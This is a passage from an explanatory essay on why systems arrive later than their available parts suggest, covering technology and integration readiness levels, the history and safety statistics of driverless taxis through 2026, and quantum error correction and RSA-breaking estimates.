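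Finally, integration is faster when people can tolerate failure. If users accept one failure in ten uses, a system of 100 parts needs each part to be about 99.9% reliable. If they accept only one in a million, each part can fail no more than about once in 100 million uses, unless the designers add backups. Trials are also cheaper when engineers can let an early version fail and learn from it. The Wrights could count a flight of less than a minute as a success, even though their machine was unfit for airline service.

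## How do engineers measure the distance from parts to a working system?

NASA and the US Department of Defense have to judge whether the technologies in a spacecraft or weapon are ready before committing billions of dollars to it. Both use technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale that runs from a basic principle to proven use. A NASA researcher devised the first version, which had seven levels, in 1974, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the congressional auditor that reviewed the X-33.

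### Nine levels for one technology

A technology's level depends on what people have demonstrated and under what conditions. The imaginary aircraft radio example comes from GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999). The middle column simplifies the Defense Department's definitions, which the spacecraft engineer Will Popovich reproduces in *The TRA Tool* (2025).

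| Level | What people have demonstrated | The radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Basic principles, then a concept for using them | Somebody has the idea for a new radio |
| 3 | The key functions, in studies and experiments | Calculations, plus tests of elements such as a circuit |
| 4 | Basic parts working together in a laboratory | (no example) |
| 5 | Parts working together in simulated realistic conditions | Hand-built versions of all the basic elements, wired together on plywood |
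| 6 | A prototype in realistic test conditions | A generic model works in a laboratory |
| 7 | A prototype in operating conditions | The radio works in a nearly final case, aboard a stand-in aircraft |
| 8 | The finished system, in tests | The final radio works in the intended cockpit, alongside the other equipment |
| 9 | The finished system, in real use | The radio works through several test missions |

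The parts first work together at level 4 in the official definitions, though in GAO's example nobody connects all the radio's elements until level 5. Realistic testing starts at level 5 or 6, and the technology is not proven in use until level 9.

People who say the building blocks exist often mean only that the parts have reached level 3 or 4. Herbert Maruska's blue-violet diode of 1972, for example, would have been at about level 3. Even when the parts are far more mature, the system may not be. Every circuit in the radio could be at level 9 in some other product, but until somebody connects them, the new radio can't be above level 3.

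A mature part can also lose its rating. Under GAO's 2020 guide, a proven technology counts as new again if engineers use it in a new way or environment. By that rule, graphite in 1939 was a mature material for electrodes but not for a nuclear reactor. Ratings can lapse with time, too. Richard Overstreet, whose company makes atomic clocks from scarce components, argued that if nobody bought a finished clock for five years, its readiness would eventually fall to zero. He spoke at a US Army workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024).

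The scale does not measure price. Ford's night-vision system had reached level 8 when the team designing a new Jaguar turned it down because it missed its cost target.

### What happened to projects that started early

For its 1999 study, GAO asked the managers of 23 technologies what level each had reached when a product or weapon programme took it on. The answers ranged from 2 to 9. Programmes whose key technologies started at levels 6 to 8 had met their targets for cost, schedule and performance, or were on course to do so. Military programmes that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had large overruns. GAO gave figures for four products:

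| Product | Levels of key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAT, a munition that finds tanks by their sound | 2–3 | 88% | 62% |
| Comanche helicopter | 3–5 | 101% | 120% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

When the BAT programme began, its acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies. The Army did not build a prototype of the sensor until more than six years later.

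The sample is small, and GAO did not choose it at random. It picked companies known for developing products quickly and weapon programmes, some with problems and some without. The managers graded their technologies in retrospect, when many already knew how the project had gone. GAO also names other causes for the overruns, such as the changes the Army made to the Comanche's scope, funding and pace to make it more affordable.

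Both products without overruns were commercial and both with overruns were military, and military programmes may run late for reasons unrelated to readiness. Two other military programmes that GAO studied, a submarine and an amphibious vehicle, used more mature technologies and stayed within 15% of their estimates, but both programmes were still at an early stage.

A comparison within the Comanche programme avoids this problem. The engine and rotor started at level 5 and contributed little to the overruns. The night-vision sensor and the integrated avionics, which combined radios, navigation and other communications, started at level 3, and about ten years later neither had passed level 5. The avionics contractor had trouble making the modules work at the same time within the size and weight limits, which is a problem of integration as much as of immature parts.

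These figures measure how far projects overran their plans, not how long the technology took. Ford's voice controls were somewhere between levels 3 and 5 in 1983. In 1993 the company found that processors were fast enough and memory cheap enough to make the technology practical. The controls reached level 8 in 1995, when Ford accepted them into the Jaguar's development programme, and appeared in the 1999 model. The Jaguar was on schedule, but anyone who said in 1983 that voice control was close because its building blocks existed would have waited about sixteen years.

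Hughes had a similar experience with a technology that started at a higher level. By 1985 it had tested prototypes of a new solar cell on the ground, which put the technology at level 6. But the company judged that the materials, reactors and test equipment needed to produce the cells were not mature enough, so it kept the cells in research. It waited about ten years in all before the cells were ready for the new satellite. Ford and Hughes avoided overruns by not promising a product until most of the uncertain work was over, although they developed their technologies no faster than other organisations might have.

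### Evidence from larger samples

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared the starting readiness levels of 28 NASA programmes with their slippage, the extra time each took as a percentage of the time originally planned. They calculated each programme's level by averaging the levels of its components, giving more weight to the expensive ones, and rounding down.

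| Level at start | Average slippage |
|---|---|
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 19% |
| 8 | 7% |

On these averages, a programme planned to take five years would take almost nine if it started at level 4, and about five years and four months if it started at level 8. They summarised the pattern with the curve

average slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level),

in which each additional level reduces the expected slippage by about 43%.

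The curve accounts for 94% of the variation in the five averages, but it would predict the delay of any one programme much less well. There were only about six programmes at each level, and at every level, including 4, at least one finished almost on time. Dubos and colleagues suspect that the punctual low-level programmes started with generous schedules, but they had no data to check this. In their model, the worst slippage at each level is roughly two and a half times the average, so a low starting level makes the finishing date both later and harder to predict.

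The evidence on weapons is more mixed. *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2012), a preliminary analysis of 32 randomly chosen weapon systems, found that less mature technology went with longer delays and higher cost growth. *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015) found that following GAO's guidance on mature technology was associated with smaller changes to the schedule but not to cost, while following its guidance on mature design was associated with better results on both. Katz's dissertation of the same title found no good evidence that the Defense Department's own guidance on maturity made a difference to either.

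Katz and colleagues measured a design's maturity by the share of its engineering drawings ready for release. Drawings of a whole weapon have to show how its parts fit together, so this measure may partly reflect progress on integration. If so, their result suggests that forecasters should ask about the state of the complete design as well as the parts.

None of these studies proves that immature technology causes delay, because ambitious projects are more likely to need new technologies and may also be difficult in other ways. The results are still useful for forecasting, since a low level can be a warning sign even if it doesn't cause the delay. But Dubos's percentages can only correct an existing schedule, so they can't supply one for a system that nobody has planned in detail.

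### Grading the links between parts

Engineers disagree about whether the technology scale already covers integration. Many of the experts GAO consulted for its 2020 guide thought it does, because the upper levels require a technology to work inside its intended system. Others worried about judging a system with many parts and connections from the levels of a few technologies. A programme manager could report that every important component has reached level 6 even though nobody has connected them all yet.

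The work that remains at that point can be substantial. At the 2024 workshop, Kory Matthews, a retired Boeing executive, put integration at 10–15% of a programme's total budget, while Michael Drews of Lockheed Martin Space put it at 25–30%. Both companies have long experience with similar machines, so the share could be larger for a new kind of system. One military official told GAO in 1999 that integrating a technology into a product was generally as difficult as inventing it.

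Sauser and colleagues therefore use a second scale, the integration readiness level (IRL), which grades the link between two technologies. They drew on Henderson and Clark's idea of architectural knowledge. Popovich lists a more recent version, whose upper levels depend on the same kinds of test as the technology scale.

| Level | 2009 version | Recent version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers have identified the interface | Same |
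| 2 | The parts can affect each other through it | Same |
| 3 | The parts can exchange data in a common language | The parts are compatible in every detail of the interface |
| 4 | There is a check that data arrive as sent | The parts work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | There is a way to start, manage and end the connection | They work together in simulated realistic conditions |
| 6 | The parts can label and translate data, including units | They work together from end to end in those conditions |
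| 7 | The link meets its requirements, such as reliability | A prototype of the system works in operating conditions |
| 8 | The link works in a test of the whole system | The finished system passes its tests |
| 9 | The link has proved itself in real use | Same |

According to Sauser and colleagues, many failed integrations never get past level 3, because people assume that two technologies are fully integrated once they can exchange information. Level 6 of the 2009 version should catch problems like the confusion over units that contributed to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. The scale's developers applied it to the orbiter and three other past cases and found that it would have drawn attention to the weak links. This was an easy test, because they already knew where the trouble had been.

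Much of the 2009 version concerns data because it grew out of a model of computer networks. It is hard to apply to something like the wall of the X-33's fuel tank, whose layers exchanged heat and force rather than data. The newer version suits such cases better, but Popovich doubts that a single number can describe an interface that is, say, mechanical, electrical and thermal at once.

### A single score for the system

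Sauser and colleagues combine the two scales into a system readiness level. They first divide every level by 9, so that each lies between 0 and 1. The score for part i is then

Sᵢ = (Tᵢ + sum of Iᵢⱼ × Tⱼ over every part j linked to i) ÷ nᵢ,

where T is a part's technology readiness, Iᵢⱼ is the readiness of the link between parts i and j, and nᵢ is the number of links that part i has, plus one. The system's score is the average of the scores of its parts.

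Suppose a system has three parts in a chain, A–B–C. All three parts are at level 9, so each T is 1, but both links are only at integration level 3, so each I is 3/9. Then

- A = (1 + 3/9) ÷ 2 = 0.67
- B = (1 + 3/9 + 3/9) ÷ 3 = 0.56
- C = (1 + 3/9) ÷ 2 = 0.67

and the system's score is their average, 0.63. If the links are only at level 1, the same calculation gives 0.51.

Sauser and colleagues tentatively match ranges of scores to the phases of a military programme. A score of 0.63 is in the range for developing and demonstrating the system (0.60 to 0.79). A score of 0.51 is in the range for an earlier phase (0.40 to 0.59), when engineers are still deciding which technologies to combine. All three parts score the maximum of nine in both cases, so the difference can't be seen from the parts alone.

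Because the formula averages, it can also give a high score to a system with a serious problem. For example, a chain of 20 parts might have every part and link at level 9 except one link in the middle, which is at level 1. The two parts it connects score 0.70 each and the other 18 score 1, so the system scores 0.97. That is in the range for systems already in service, even though this one may not work at all.

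Sauser and colleagues advise managers to look at the scores of individual parts as well as the average. In this example, the two scores of 0.70 would stand out. They illustrate the method with a Navy system of 20 technologies, using made-up levels. The system scores 0.76 overall, but one technology at level 9 scores only 0.58 because both its links are at level 5. Replacing the average with the lowest level would make weak points obvious, but Popovich thinks both methods oversimplify.

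### Objections and replies

Technology and integration levels are ranks, and the distance between neighbouring ranks can vary. In the formula, raising a part from level 1 to level 2 adds as much to the score as raising it from 8 to 9, even though the first step may need only a paper describing an application and the second may need a successful space mission.

Sauser and colleagues concede that their method resembles a student's grade average, which also turns ranks into numbers. They conclude that it can track one system over time but is a doubtful way to compare different systems, just as it is hard to compare a physics student's average with a biology student's. This seriously limits its use in forecasting, because a forecaster would like to know how long other systems took after reaching the same score.

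Some engineers at the 2024 workshop rejected the idea of a formula. Jane Pinelis of Johns Hopkins University argued that the right weights differ from one mission to another, so a single equation for all of them could be dangerous. AI specialists doubted the levels themselves. Scott Fisher, who worked on integration for the military AI programme Project Maven, said the generic integration levels did not help at all and AI would need its own.

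The levels also depend on who assigns them. Popovich warns that sellers may overstate a technology's readiness, while people applying for development money may understate it. Engineers can count an earlier product as a prototype, or choose an easier test environment and call it realistic. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, people interpreted the levels so differently that the laboratory stopped using the numbers and wrote explanations instead.

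A partial remedy is to require evidence for each level. GAO's 2020 guide recommends an independent team that documents its ratings with test reports and similar records. Brian Sauser told the workshop that this should add little work, since engineers produce most of the evidence anyway. Others still expected delays and extra paperwork, and several participants opposed making integration levels a condition for a programme to proceed. Overstreet called such assessments "time spent not getting stuff done".

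Even some people who disliked the scale's numbers defended the scale. Many participants thought it gave engineers a common vocabulary for discussing integration, and Matthews said it had helped Boeing find problems at important interfaces early in development. A forecaster can likewise use it as a list of questions, such as whether anyone has connected two particular parts and whether they worked together in a laboratory or in realistic conditions. The answers are informative even if nobody combines them into a score.

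Readiness levels don't show how long the rest of the work will take. Steven Hirshorn, an engineer at NASA, pointed out that they show how mature a technology is but not how hard it will be to mature further. One technology at level 4 could be two years from level 9 and another twenty. NASA uses a separate measure for this difficulty, called the "advancement degree of difficulty", and two members of the workshop's planning committee thought it a valuable addition to the readiness scales. It also relies on judgement about work that hasn't been done yet.

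Progress up the scales isn't steady either. In Popovich's sample projections for spacecraft, the system's score climbs sharply once final assembly and testing begin, because parts can then go from level 6 to level 8 and links from level 4 to level 8. He doesn't know what pace is normal and proposes reconstructing the scores of past programmes to find out. Without such a record, a forecaster can't reliably convert a score of 0.63 into a number of years.

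## What did self-driving cars show about the last stretch?

A self-driving car needs sensors, a map, software that recognises what the sensors detect, a planner that decides what to do next, and a computer fast enough to run them all. In 1987 Brooks heard a talk about a car that had driven itself on a freeway outside Munich. Californians could not take a driverless taxi on a freeway until November 2025, 38 years later. The state banned such trips a year after that.

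### From the desert to the first public service

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles set off, equipped with laser scanners, radar, cameras and satellite positioning. The best one travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles, using much the same kinds of sensors. Stanford University's winning team had concentrated on software, including a program that learned what drivable ground looked like by comparing camera images with laser measurements. Nearly all the parts needed for this task therefore existed in 2004, but it took another 19 months to make them work together.

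DARPA's Urban Challenge of November 2007 added moving traffic. Six of eleven vehicles completed about 60 miles on the streets of a former air base while obeying traffic rules. Most of the finishers carried a new component, a spinning unit with 64 lasers that measured distances in every direction. But DARPA supplied a map of the course, and the course had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

Google hired several of the contestants and started its own project in 2009. Its engineers mapped each road in detail beforehand, so the car could compare what it detected with what should be there. In 2012 Brooks rode in one of Google's cars onto Highway 101 near San Francisco and safely back. The same year, neural networks outperformed older methods of labelling images, and they later gave the cars much better perception. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in a Google car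 that had no steering wheel.

By 2015 every obvious component existed, and Google had demonstrated the complete system on a public road. Its project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Waymo first opened a driverless service to the general public in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

### What companies promised

The people building the cars expected to move much faster than this.

| Date | Who | Promise | What happened |
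|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | His son, then 11, would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | In late 2019 Waymo was carrying passengers near Phoenix, mostly with a safety driver |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk of Tesla | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Tesla's customers still had to supervise their cars |
| August 2016 | Ford | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" taxi without pedals in 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
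| November 2017 | General Motors | Large-scale driverless taxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | It had about 1,500 by May 2025 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk | "Very confident" of Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in every car |

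Tesla came closest to claiming that all the building blocks were there. In October 2016 it announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving, with the software to follow. It later had to put more powerful computers in many of those cars, so the hardware was incomplete too.

These examples are not unusually bad. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 predictions by executives that Brooks collected in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. His standard is strict, since he doesn't consider a car self-driving if it sometimes needs remote human help.

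### Rare situations

Most driving is routine, so a short demonstration mostly tests routine driving. The developer can also choose the route, the weather and the time of day. A public service has to deal with whatever happens on the road, including a great many kinds of unusual events.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each arises once in 100 million miles. A car would meet one of them about every 100,000 miles. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, so they would have met about 13. Suppose also that cars unprepared for these situations kill someone one time in a hundred. They would cause one death every 10 million miles, about ten times the rate for human drivers, but would probably drive 1.3 million miles without killing anyone.

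To match human drivers, this car would have to handle 900 of the 1,000 kinds. If its engineers could learn about each kind only by meeting it on the road, they would need

100 million × ln(10) = 230 million miles

to meet 90% of them. These numbers are invented, and engineers can also stage odd situations on test tracks and in simulators. A good system can also cope with some situations it has never met, as people do. But the example shows how a car can work nearly all the time and still need years of development.

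These situations are often hard because of how the components work together. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled over, as its designers intended after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible, but the car had misjudged the kind of collision. Brooks notes that Cruise was not entirely open about the accident. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors shut the business down in December 2024.

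Brooks had a less serious encounter in November 2025. A delivery truck stood outside his house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out from the back. An empty Waymo car came down the hill and tried to squeeze past, and Brooks walked towards it to make it reverse. It tried to get past twice more before it turned round, and he suspects it did so only after a remote worker stepped in. He thinks any human driver would have realised that the truck was going to leave uphill.

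Better sensors alone would not solve this kind of problem. *TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware Universe, a free driving program, in a simulator that gave it perfect information about the traffic lights and every object around it. The program still crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Waymo's software is clearly much better than this, and the simulator was designed to expose dangerous events. Still, the result shows how much work can remain when one component is perfect.

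Waymo's cars handle some of the remaining cases by sending a request for advice to a person. This works well unless too many cars send requests at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. According to a Waymo statement quoted by Brooks, the cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent requests faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo paused the service.

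An example with made-up numbers shows why the staff fell behind. If 1,000 cars each need one minute of help an hour, about 17 people can handle the average load. If a power cut makes every car need a minute of help every five minutes, the company needs 200 people. The cars' problems shared a cause, as did the failures of the two O-rings in Challenger's booster joints.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

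Even after engineers have fixed most of the rare failures, it takes a very long time to show that they have. Human drivers in the US have caused about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). For simplicity, suppose that people have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The chance that an equally dangerous driverless car completes n miles without a fatal crash is

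(1 − 1/100,000,000)ⁿ.

To show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than people, n must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99999999) ≈ 300 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation with a rate of 1.09 deaths and got 275 million miles. Even with no deaths, a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure a fatality rate like the human one to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before they put cars on sale.

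At the pace of Google's early testing, driving 300 million miles would have taken more than a thousand years. By 2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace that would cover the distance in about a year and a half. But it could drive that much only because it was already carrying passengers. The strongest evidence that the service was safe could come only from running it, so Waymo had to start with weaker evidence and expand gradually.

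The simple calculation also stops working after the first fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed someone. If every fatal crash counts regardless of blame, the first raises the requirement from 300 million miles to about 474 million, and a second raises it to about 630 million. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles from a few years ago may be weak evidence about today's cars (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

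### The position in late 2026

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared after fewer miles. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company's figures imply about 183 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the 1,024 for average human drivers over the same distance on similar streets. They also imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers.

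Waymo did this analysis itself, and it raised the figure for human drivers to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Insurance claims also show a reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids.

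The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller advantage. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the difference was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's data, which cover injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. The size of the advantage depends on which crashes are counted and which human drivers Waymo is compared with, but Waymo had the lower crash rate in every city that either analysis reports.

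Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets, so none of this settles how well the cars drive on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, where Brooks had his successful ride in 2012. Another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as it had after similar incidents in May. The company says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the latest incidents.

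Construction closures are hard for self-driving cars partly because data from different components can conflict. The stored map may show an open lane where the cameras detect cones, and the planning software must choose which to rely on. It can choose wrongly even when the map and cameras are both excellent.

The freeway service had covered only five of Waymo's operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets in mid-November.

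### Who was wrong, and by how much?

Someone who said in 2015 that self-driving cars were close because all the parts existed would have been right about a first working example, since Mahan took his ride that year. But a dependable taxi that anyone in a large, dense city could order was still about nine years away. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024, and the service did not yet include freeways.

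Commercial success is still uncertain. Brooks put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year at the start of 2026, after it raised $5.6 billion for expansion. The main economic attraction of a driverless taxi is saving the driver's pay, but Waymo still pays remote staff to advise its cars. It also pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

The forecast was most wrong about wide use. In 2020, when Tesla was supposed to have robotaxis on the road, Waymo's public service covered part of one metropolitan area. Even at 4 million miles a week, Waymo accounts for about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive. Promises of wide service by 2020 were therefore at least six years early.

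Many people then made the opposite mistake and wrote the technology off. In October 2022, two years after Waymo opened its service near Phoenix, Bloomberg Businessweek ran the headline "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". After the setbacks of 2023, sceptics may have felt "ultimately validated", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). But while California had suspended Cruise, Waymo kept operating, and its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. People who concluded from Cruise's failure that driverless taxis were not coming were proved wrong within 18 months.

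Extrapolating that growth did not work either. Waymo's weekly rides had been doubling about every five months, and eWeek wrote that they would probably reach a million by early 2026 if the trend continued. Growth then slowed, and in November 2026 Waymo still described the weekly number only as more than half a million.

Brooks is a more careful sceptic, because he published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. For most of them, he gave the earliest year the event could happen.

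| Prediction | Earliest date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo's service near Phoenix opened in October 2020, but Brooks counts no service with remote helpers |
| A freeway lane where driverless cars communicate and travel close together | 2024 | None by that date |
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
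| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest cities | 2028 | Open |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in an area | 2032 | Waymo offered something similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |

This format favours a pessimist, because a prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2024 is wrong only if it happens sooner, and counts as correct even if it never happens. Brooks's forecast that a major city will ban parking and human drivers from a substantial area is a better test, because he also gave a latest date, 2031.

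Brooks was most clearly wrong about when a driverless taxi service would take passengers anywhere in its area. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", but objects that people still help the cars remotely. That help matters a great deal for Waymo's costs and for what happens in a power cut, but much less to a passenger who wants to get across town. By the passenger's standard, Brooks's earliest date was eight years too late, and General Motors was about five years too early when it promised taxis in dense cities for 2019.

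Brooks's predictions about how fast the service would spread have been much more accurate. In January 2026 Waymo operated in five cities, and he thought it had a good chance of doubling that number during the year. By September it was in 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That is faster than he expected, but his next prediction will be wrong only if Waymo or its rivals reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities by the end of 2027.

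## Is it enough that each part has worked somewhere? Quantum computers and fusion

Waymo was already carrying passengers while its engineers worked on the rare cases. Quantum computers and fusion power plants are at an earlier stage. Nearly every part has worked somewhere, but nobody has made all of them work in one machine. Physicists in both fields listed long ago what such a machine would need, so anyone can check item by item whether the parts have worked.

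### A parts list for quantum computers

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of both. A qubit is a quantum system with two levels, such as two energy states of an atom. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, and for a few tasks a quantum computer can use this to find an answer in far fewer steps. The best-known example is Shor's algorithm of 1994, which finds the factors of large numbers and could therefore break RSA, a widely used form of encryption.

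The IBM physicist David DiVincenzo (2000), in *The Physical Implementation of Quantum Computation*, listed five requirements for the hardware:

1. Well-understood qubits, in a system that can grow.
2. A way to set them all to a known starting state.
3. Qubits that keep their state for much longer than one operation takes.
4. A set of basic operations from which any calculation can be built.
5. A way to measure particular qubits.

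He added two more for machines that send qubits to each other: converting stationary qubits into travelling ones, usually particles of light, and sending those reliably.

In 2000 each kind of hardware was strong on some of these requirements and weak on others. Experimenters had run small calculations on molecules in a liquid, but they could not cool the molecules into a known starting state, and the method could not scale up without one. They could set trapped ions with lasers, but the ions interacted only through a shared vibration, which let in noise and made it hard to run many operations at once. Designs with qubits side by side on a chip were better suited to simultaneous operations, but many still lacked a fully working way to measure the qubits.

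DiVincenzo thought nobody could tell how, or whether, all the requirements for a quantum computer could be met. He also warned that tests of an isolated qubit can mislead, because a qubit's lifetime depends on its surroundings. For example, a spin deep inside a perfect crystal may behave differently near the surface, next to the structures that control it.

A quarter of a century later, *Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2025) reported that proof-of-concept experiments had demonstrated all the basic functions. But the best results still come from different types of hardware. Superconducting circuits, which Google and IBM use, can complete a round of error correction in about a microsecond, but the chips that have done so have only about a hundred qubits. Experimenters have trapped more than 6,000 neutral atoms at once, according to *Shor's algorithm is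 possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), but they have computed with only hundreds. Measuring an atom so that it can be reused immediately takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, which *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) calls a major bottleneck. Trapped ions make fewer errors than superconducting circuits, but a round of error correction typically takes them about a millisecond.

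Engineers can't simply combine these strengths. A carmaker can buy its battery from one company and its motor from another, but speed and accuracy are both properties of the qubit itself. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates that a million qubits with fast cycles could break RSA-2048, the common version with a 2,048-bit number, in eight hours. A million trapped ions would take almost three months, even with a tenth of the error rate.

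### The error threshold

Good physical qubits make roughly one error in every 1,000 operations. Useful calculations need an error rate of about one in ten billion or lower, according to *Scalable logical qubits* (Troyer, Nayak and Martinis, 2026). Quantum error correction is meant to close this gap by spreading the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. Measuring that information directly would disturb it, so the machine repeatedly measures helper qubits that reveal whether their neighbours are still consistent. An ordinary computer, the decoder, then works out which errors have probably occurred.

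Extra qubits also bring extra errors, so the method works only if the physical error rate p is below a threshold, p₀. For the surface code, the most widely studied scheme,

logical error rate ∝ (p ÷ p₀)^((d + 1) ÷ 2).

The distance d measures the size of the code, which uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits. If p is below the threshold p₀, each increase of two in d divides the logical error rate by about p₀ ÷ p. If p is above the threshold, a larger code raises the logical error rate. As with k in Fermi's reactor, building a bigger machine does not help if the value is even slightly on the wrong side of the threshold.

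*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports that Google's Willow chip crossed the error-correction threshold. The error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the code distance grew by two, from 3 to 5 to 7. The largest code used 101 qubits and made an error in 0.143% of cycles. It preserved its information for 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

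If the same factor holds for larger codes, ten more steps, to a distance of 27, would divide the logical error rate by 2.14¹⁰, or about 2,000, bringing it below one in a million. Each logical qubit would then need 1,457 physical qubits. Halving the physical error rate would cut the logical error rate at that size by a factor of about 2¹⁴, or 16,000.

This was strong evidence that error correction works as the theory predicts, but the experiment did not combine all its parts. The distance-7 code stored information but performed no calculations. Google decoded its errors after the experiment, and demonstrated real-time decoding, which a working computer needs, on a different chip with a smaller code. In a separate test with a simpler code, bursts of errors hit about 30 neighbouring qubits roughly once an hour, and the team did not know the cause. Such rare bursts would have been much harder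 to notice at the error rates of earlier chips.

Other groups have since joined more of the parts. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine. Helios performed operations on logical qubits during active error correction, with about 3 errors per 10,000 two-qubit operations. These operations can't carry out every calculation, and the error rate is still far too high for long ones. Hughes's *A new record in quantum error correction* (November 2026) reports a failure rate of 0.0005% on Helios. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports that IBM entangled logical qubits and used three of them to teleport a quantum state, with errors in just under 1% of rounds.

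Troyer and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft, argue that people now use the term "logical qubit" for demonstrations with very different abilities. Their updated parts list resembles DiVincenzo's, but it requires every function to work on hundreds or thousands of logical qubits during repeated error correction, with a decoder fast enough to keep up. Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet. With a fixed number of physical qubits, for example, designers must choose between more logical qubits and more reliable ones.

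### How big a machine would break RSA?

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) estimated that fewer than a million qubits could break RSA-2048 in less than a week. In 2019, Gidney and a colleague had estimated 20 million. Both estimates made the same assumptions about the hardware, so the twentyfold reduction came entirely from better algorithms and error correction.

Newer designs need even fewer qubits but have stricter hardware requirements. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), for example, uses a type of superconducting qubit that strongly suppresses one of the two basic kinds of error.

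| Estimate | Qubits | Time | What the hardware must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney's 2019 estimate | 20 million | 8 hours | Connect each qubit to its neighbours on a grid, with one error per 1,000 operations |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
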